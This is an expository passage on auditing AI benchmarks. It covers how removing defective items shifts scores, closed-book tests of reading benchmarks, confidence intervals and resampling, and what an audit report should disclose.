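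The agent audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks using only the files. It reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share with major issues ranged from 13.2% in maths to 42.2% in safety. Wang and colleagues left out general text benchmarks, so the audit has no figure for reading comprehension. In the closest group, search and retrieval, 17.1% of tasks had major issues reported, with individual benchmarks ranging from almost none to 28%.

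Reviewers checked samples of the agent's reports to estimate how often it was right. The strict column includes only full matches with the reviewers' judgement, and the lenient column also includes partial matches.

| Reports checked | Number | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major issues, files only | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor issues, files only | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major issues on SWE-bench Verified, with records of attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

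With 56 reports, the true strict figure for major issues could be from about 60% to 83%. If 73% held everywhere, roughly a fifth of the tasks would have a confirmed major issue. This estimate is rough because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks and some tasks had several reports. The agent also misses problems. It fully identified 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed.

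Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major issues, and to 90.8% when they also removed those with minor ones. The top three systems kept their ranks, but some lower down moved by up to eight places.

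A score can rise after filtering even if none of the removed tasks were defective. If a system solves 400 of 500 tasks and an auditor removes 50 sound ones that it failed, its score rises from 80% to 89%. Wang and colleagues checked whether the agent was just flagging tasks that models had failed. It also flagged many that models had passed, so it probably wasn't selecting tasks on failure alone. A stricter test would have people review flagged and unflagged tasks with the same pass rate, without knowing which were flagged, and compare the defect rates.

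### Does cleaning make a test easier and narrower?

Removing every disputed item may leave an easier test that covers less, because people argue most about items that call for judgement, and those may be the items worth having. Some evidence supports this objection. Questions about experiments, as opposed to established concepts, were especially common among the 20 hardest in *BioEVAL*, and Ye and colleagues have withheld 16 of those 20 from scoring. Alam's exclusions from Probity removed most of its arithmetic. Wang and colleagues define a task with a minor issue as one that a competent person can still solve, so removing all such tasks removes some legitimate difficulty. The cleaned reading sets are also too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. OpenAI's o1 made no errors on two of them and five on the third.

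One reply is that difficulty caused by mistakes is not worth keeping. When errors on a reading set fall from 22% to 6% after cleaning, the set has become easier, but mostly by losing questions that a careful reader would also fail. Cleaning can also make real weaknesses easier to see. Among the remaining errors, Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models incorrectly answered questions about which of two events happened second. When they generated more such questions, three models gave the wrong event more than 85% of the time.

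Keeping the questions that models fail doesn't guarantee a broad test either. The writers who tried to fool UnifiedQA drifted towards "how many" questions and generic ones such as "which of the following is correct?", because those fooled the model.

Repairing defective questions avoids part of the problem. Ye and colleagues plan to revise 19 of their 21 withheld questions and return them to the benchmark. When two answers are defensible, the benchmark can accept either, as Vendrow and colleagues did for many reading questions. They still removed 193 of the 750, because repairing a badly written question often means writing a new one.

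The objection is strong when an auditor deletes items because a model flagged them or because readers disagreed. It is much weaker when the item has a specific fault that a second person has confirmed without knowing how the models scored. An auditor who removes items for such faults should publish scores on both the full and the cleaned set, so that readers can see how much the removals change the results.

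The auditor can also correct for a change in the mix of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 600 lookup items and 400 multi-step items, and the audit removes 20 lookup items and 200 multi-step items. A model that scores 95% on sound lookup items and 70% on sound multi-step items will score 88.6% on the remaining items. Weighting the two scores 60 to 40, as in the original benchmark, gives 85%. This works only if enough multi-step items remain. If only 20 remained, the 70% score would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, and the benchmark's makers would have to write new multi-step items.

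## Reporting an audit, with a worked example

To judge a change in scores between the full and cleaned sets, readers need to know how the auditor cleaned the benchmark. An invented example shows what to publish. A benchmark has 400 four-option items about short public notices, and its makers claim that it tests whether models can answer questions from a text. The auditor uses three models from different companies, called P, Q and R. The auditor uses P and Q to help decide which items to remove, and takes the headline results from R because it plays no part in that decision.

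### From counts to scores

R answers 352 of the 400 items correctly (88.0%) with the text. Without the text, and with a prompt that requires it to choose an option, it answers 164 correctly (41.0%). Text informativity is the difference, 47 points. If R had done no better than chance without the text, it would have scored about 25% and the difference would have been 63 points.

Rescaled to correct for guessing, the closed-book score is (4 × 0.41 − 1) / 3 = 0.21. This score could mean that 21% of the items are guessable, or that a larger share are partly guessable. If R could reliably answer 85 items and guessed blindly at the other 315, it would get about 85 + 79 = 164 right. It would also get about 164 right if it could rule out two wrong options on 256 items, guessed between the remaining two, and guessed blindly at the other 144 items (128 + 36). In the first case 85 questions need replacing,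 and in the second most items need better wrong options. The auditor has to run each item several times to find out which case applies.

The 400 items are a sample of the questions that the makers could have written in the same way, so the score needs an interval. For a proportion p from n items, the Wilson method gives:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.41, n = 400 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval for the closed-book score is 36.3% to 45.9%, or 0.15 to 0.28 on the rescaled measure. The whole interval is above the 25% expected from guessing, so luck is unlikely to explain R's score.

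An interval for the 47-point difference requires the results for each item:

| | Right without the text | Wrong without the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the text** | 152 | 200 |
| **Wrong with the text** | 12 | 36 |

Only the items where the two results differ affect the gap in accuracy. If b items are right only with the text and c only without it, the standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Here that is √(212 − 88.4) / 400 = 0.028, so the interval runs from about 42 to 52 points. R got 12 items right only without the text. These are a quarter of the 48 items it failed with the text, which is the share blind guessing would produce, so they need not mean that the texts are misleading.

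### Fifty items read by people

The auditor also draws 50 of the 400 items at random and has three people solve them. Two items are defective, one because its reference answer is wrong and the other because it has two defensible answers. The observed rate is 4%, and the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 13.5%, or between 4 and 54 items in the whole benchmark. The simpler formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) would put the lower limit at −1.4%, which is why the Wilson method is better for small samples and rare defects.

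Finding no defects would not have shown that the benchmark had none. If 6% of its items were defective, a random sample of 50 would contain no defective items about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). In general, after n clean items, the defect rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 items and 1% after 300. For a benchmark of only 400 items, about 210 clean ones are enough to support a claim of "less than 1%", because the sample then covers more than half of the items.

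### Two ways to word the result

A benchmark paper might report the audit like this:

> Removing the text lowers accuracy by 47 points, which shows that our questions require reading. Human annotators also validated the questions.

The numbers are correct, but a reader can't tell that R answered 164 questions without reading anything, or that the annotators saw an eighth of the items and found two faults. A better version is longer:

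> Model R answered 88.0% of the 400 items correctly with the text and 41.0% without it (95% interval 36.3–45.9%). Guessing would give 25%, so many answers don't depend fully on the text. Three readers solved 50 random items and found 2 defective, which is compatible with a defect rate of 1.1–13.5% in the full set. We removed 68 items under rules we wrote before the runs. R still answered 33.4% of the remaining 332 correctly without the text. We did not test whether the items need more than one step of reasoning.

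The last sentence matters because people often cite reading benchmarks as tests of reasoning, and neither the closed-book runs nor the readers tested whether this one measures reasoning.

### The report table

The remaining details fit in one table:

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Evidence search | 371 items verified present, 9 absent, 20 not checkable because they have no stored quote. A reader confirmed 6 of the 9; the other 3 need a calculation from numbers in the text |
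| Models and dates | P, Q and R, with exact version names; all runs from 2 to 6 November 2026 |
| Prompts | Full wording in an appendix. Closed-book prompts contain one question and its shuffled options, with no title or file name |
| Abstention rule | R has to choose an option in the headline run. When free to decline, it gets 88 right and 33 wrong, and declines 279 |
| Runs per item | P and Q: ten without the text. R: five with the text, five without it and five free to decline. The first run of each kind is the headline |
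| Annotators and agreement | Three paid readers who wrote none of the items. All three gave the same answer on 44 of 50 items; Krippendorff's alpha 0.89 |
| Items removed | 60 guessable (P and Q each right in at least six of ten closed-book runs), 6 without evidence, 1 with a wrong reference answer, 1 ambiguous |
| R with the text | Before removal 88.0% (352 of 400), after 88.0% (292 of 332) |
| R without the text | Before removal 41.0% (164 of 400), after 33.4% (111 of 332) |

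The abstention rule changes the result more than anything else in the table. R scores 41% closed-book when it has to choose an answer and 22% when it can decline. Reporting only the 22% would make the items look impossible to guess.

R's score with the text is the same before and after the removals only because two changes cancel out. R had answered 58 of the 60 guessable items correctly, so removing them alone would lower its score to 86.5%. It had matched the reference answer on only 2 of the 8 defective items, so removing those alone would raise it to 89.3%. The auditor should report the effect of each group of removals separately. Alam gives a similar warning about the seven ambiguous items excluded from Probity, the benchmark of financing documents. The models had failed all seven, so excluding them raised measured accuracy.

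It is easy to forget to record exact model versions. Alam recorded the data, the number of runs and the settings, but not the build of each model. By the time of the repair experiment, the two locally installed models were gone, so Alam had to obtain them again and could show only that the new copies behaved like the old ones. A company can also change a model it hosts without renaming it, so the date of each run matters too.

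Audits that repeat each question also need to check that the model produced a new response each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, Anand (2026) asked each judge to score the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were copies of an earlier response, because the service that passed on the requests was saving and reusing responses. Anand noticed the problem because the records included an identifier for each response. In a closed-book audit, the same problem would make a single answer look like ten consistent ones across ten runs.

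### Why to resample items

R's five closed-book runs with a forced choice produce 2,000 responses. If 41% are correct and the auditor puts n = 2,000 into the Wilson formula, the interval shrinks to 38.9–43.2%, less than half its previous width. That interval is too narrow because R tends to repeat its answers across runs. Its fifth answer to a question about a ferry fare adds little to the first four, and if it always gave the same answer, five runs would provide no more information about the items than one.

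A bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole items:

1. Draw 400 items at random from the 400, with repeats allowed.
2. For each item drawn, keep all its responses together, including those with and without the text.
3. Calculate the scores and their difference.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The same rule applies when several models answer each item, as in Probity. If the benchmark has several items per text, the auditor should sample whole texts, because one badly chosen text can affect all its items.

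Resampling items is right for a claim about questions of this kind in general. A claim about R's performance on only these 400 items needs to account only for variation between runs, which is smaller. In the example, R's other four runs gave between 157 and 170 correct answers. A report should state which claim its interval supports.

### Fixing the rules before the runs

The auditor in the example removed items that P and Q each answered correctly in at least six of ten closed-book runs. A threshold of five or seven would also have been reasonable, and so would letting the models decline to answer. An auditor who chooses these rules after seeing the results can pick whichever combination makes the benchmark look best, perhaps without noticing. Writing down and dating the rules before seeing the results prevents this.

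Without a fixed threshold, someone could easily have presented Alam's failed prediction about better excerpts as a success, because unstable answers fell by about a fifth. One of the three tasks improved a lot, with its unstable share falling from 0.611 to 0.306, while the other two stayed level or got slightly worse. Alam reports this split but draws no conclusion from it, because it wasn't part of the written plan.

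The paper also has a table of claims that the data didn't support, beginning with this prediction. Another unsupported claim was that a model's average hides a much less stable category of clauses. In the median model configuration, the worst category looked 2.64 times as unstable as the average. Alam withdrew the claim because no configuration's worst category was clearly above its average when the cautious ends of the intervals were compared.

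Alam turned the faults found in Probity into eight checks for benchmark makers to run before release:

1. Identify each item's source document by its content, never by its file name or number, and report how many items were matched in each way.
2. Check that the supporting quote occurs in that document.
3. Check separately that the quote occurs in the text the model receives.
4. Count items as present, absent or not checkable.
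5. Give a specific reason for every rejected item.
6. Run the checking program on items known to be good before acting on its rejections.
7. Separate items whose evidence is absent from items whose answer has to be computed.
8. Put the threshold for any repair experiment in writing before collecting the data.

These checks locate the evidence for an answer but don't establish that the reference answer is right. One person wrote all of Probity's labels, and nobody has labelled the items a second time, so Alam has no agreement figure. Alam released 154 items in random order with the labels removed, along with instructions and a scoring program, so anyone can label them independently. The release also includes all 112,800 model responses.

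### When the audit itself is faulty

An audit report should disclose any mistakes by the auditor that affected the results. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. Each of its 1,533 usable chat items has a message, a reference reply and a list of the earlier messages that the reply depends on. The auditor was a model that had played no part in building the items. It checked all of them, following an instruction written before anyone read the results.

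That instruction misdescribed the reference replies to messages that open a conversation and gave no guidance on groups of messages written by the companion. Behnam and colleagues corrected the instruction, repeated the audit and published both sets of results.

| | First instruction | Corrected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Items audited | 1,533 | 1,530 |
| Items with a major finding | 952 (62%) | 633 (41%) |
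| Major findings about the wording of an explanation only | 396 | 91 |
| Items with a finding classed as material | 459 | 443 |

A reader who saw only the first column would think most items had a major problem, and one who saw only the second couldn't tell how much the findings depend on the auditor's instructions. For 1,434 of 1,530 items, the two audits agreed on whether a finding was material, so the faulty instruction mainly produced complaints about wording.

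Behnam and colleagues also estimated the audit's error rates. They read flagged items by hand and confirmed a defect in between half and three-quarters of them, depending on the type of item. They also read 119 unflagged items and found no defect in the reference replies or the cited messages. By the 3/n rule, the audit could still be missing defects in up to about 2.5% of such items, the limit they report.

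The benchmark's other part, a set of 3,312 written questions, did much worse. The auditing model flagged a content defect in 51.3% of them, mostly because a late rewrite of the conversations had changed some facts. For example, a question could refer to a Tuesday that had become a Wednesday in the conversation. Rewording the questions and replacing some of them reduced the rate to 28.8%. This is still high, though some of these flags may be false alarms, as they were for the chat items.

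The repairs also changed what the benchmark measured. A keyword search program's score for finding the needed messages in its top five results rose from 0.356 to 0.480, because the repaired questions again used the same words as the messages. The earlier score had partly reflected faults in the questions. Behnam and colleagues publish the defect rate after each repair and keep 67 withdrawn chat items in the released files, with the reason each was withdrawn.

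### Releasing results for every item

An audit report needs the results for each item as well as the totals. R got 352 items right with the text and 164 without it, but the interval for the difference also depends on how many items R got right both times. If R had got all 164 right with the text as well, the margin would be about 4.9 points either way. With the smallest possible overlap, 116 items, it would be 6.9.

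*Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark's validity can't be established without such data. One example is a set of 1,000 simple deduction questions from the bAbI benchmark. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. If the set measures only deduction, a model's success shouldn't depend on which animal is the answer. But when Jiang and colleagues grouped the items by which models passed them, they found three groups that largely corresponded to the answers. Models apparently did better on some items because they tended to name certain animals as frightening, which the overall score doesn't show.

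They also used item results to check the claim by MMLU-Pro's makers that it is less noisy than MMLU. Across about 70 models for each benchmark, MMLU-Pro had far fewer items on which stronger models did no better than weaker ones, which supports the claim, though some such items remained even after expert review. Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection, OpenEval, with more than 8 million responses to over 225,000 items.

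The main objection to publishing items is that they end up in training data, and other researchers have proposed encrypting benchmark data for this reason. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favors the companies that have access, and that open results help outsiders detect contamination. Their reply is convincing for benchmarks that are already public, but weaker for a new reading benchmark, where every leaked answer makes a later closed-book run harder to interpret. A reasonable compromise is to publish item numbers, right-or-wrong results and reasons for removal, and to put the questions and responses in an encrypted file. That file also has to include the options the models chose, because an option marked "right" reveals the answer.

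Few papers release enough to support such reanalysis. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examined 23 papers on software that diagnoses faults in large computer systems. Seven had released case-by-case outputs for at least one method, but none of the 21 papers whose releases could be checked had released them for every method and dataset in its main comparison.

### What checklists require and how often papers comply

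Several checklists published since 2024 cover parts of the report table. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, each worth 0 to 15 points. The criteria include reporting human and random-guessing performance, reporting statistical significance and providing a script that reproduces the results. The benchmarks averaged 5.6 points for statistical significance and 3.75 for the script. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to justify the sample size, report uncertainty, test for contamination and analyse errors. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with every skipped item explained. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also includes items for evidence that the reference answers are valid and for a plan reported before the evaluation runs.

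*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires reports with a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. A report without a human baseline must explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none.

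The conditions under which people are tested can change the conclusion. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions about images. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition and 6 scored higher than people in the second. For a reading benchmark, the equivalent conditions are the time limit, whether people saw the question before the text, and whether they could search the text.

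The table shows how often papers report such information.

| Survey | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 24 benchmarks | 14 reported neither repeated runs nor uncertainty; 17 had no easy script for reproducing the results |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 language-model benchmarks | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests; 32.4% compared models with a human baseline |
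| Balepur and colleagues | 39 papers introducing multiple-choice benchmarks | 23% reported no quality control; 49% didn't compare their quality with other datasets |
| Kang and colleagues | 101 papers on image-question benchmarks | 51.5% had no human baseline; 27.7% gave a human score without the number of people |
| Anand | 227 papers that compare systems using model judges | 70.0% gave the number of items, 45.8% any uncertainty and 38.8% the judge's version; 19.8% stated whether they repeated the evaluation |

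The percentages are approximate. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a statistic similar to kappa. Anand used a model to code the papers, and reports 227 eligible papers in the text but 92 above the results table. The surveys also cover different kinds of papers, so they can't show whether reporting has improved since 2024. Each survey found that many papers give a score without the information needed to judge how precise it is.

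A benchmark can also meet most of these requirements without a closed-book run. None of the 14 criteria that Reuel and colleagues apply to a benchmark's design requires a score with the text removed. The closest advice comes from Bean and colleagues, who recommend separately testing any world knowledge that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. The makers of a reading benchmark should therefore add the closed-book score to whichever checklist they use.

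### The incentive to leave out bad results

If the makers of a new benchmark publish a closed-book score of 41%, reviewers may reject the paper, and a rival benchmark that was never tested this way will look better. Kaushik and Lipton suspected in 2018 that papers introducing datasets were more likely to be accepted if they left out such unfavourable tests, but they offered no data on acceptance rates. They did find that the paper introducing the Children's Book Test gave question-only results for simpler models but not for its best one. The omission may have been an oversight, but it was important, because Kaushik and Lipton's own question-only model beat 16 of the 19 results the paper had reported for predicting missing names.

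Asking benchmark makers to be honest won't do much while they can leave out a closed-book score without penalty. Conferences could require the score for every benchmark presented as a test of reading, which would remove the advantage of omitting it. Benchmark makers could publish their audit plan before the runs, so that a missing result would be noticeable. Outsiders can run the test themselves if the items are available, and for 400 short questions it costs very little. Until such scores are routine, readers should treat a missing one as unknown, because a benchmark with a reported score of 41% may well be harder to guess than one with no reported score.
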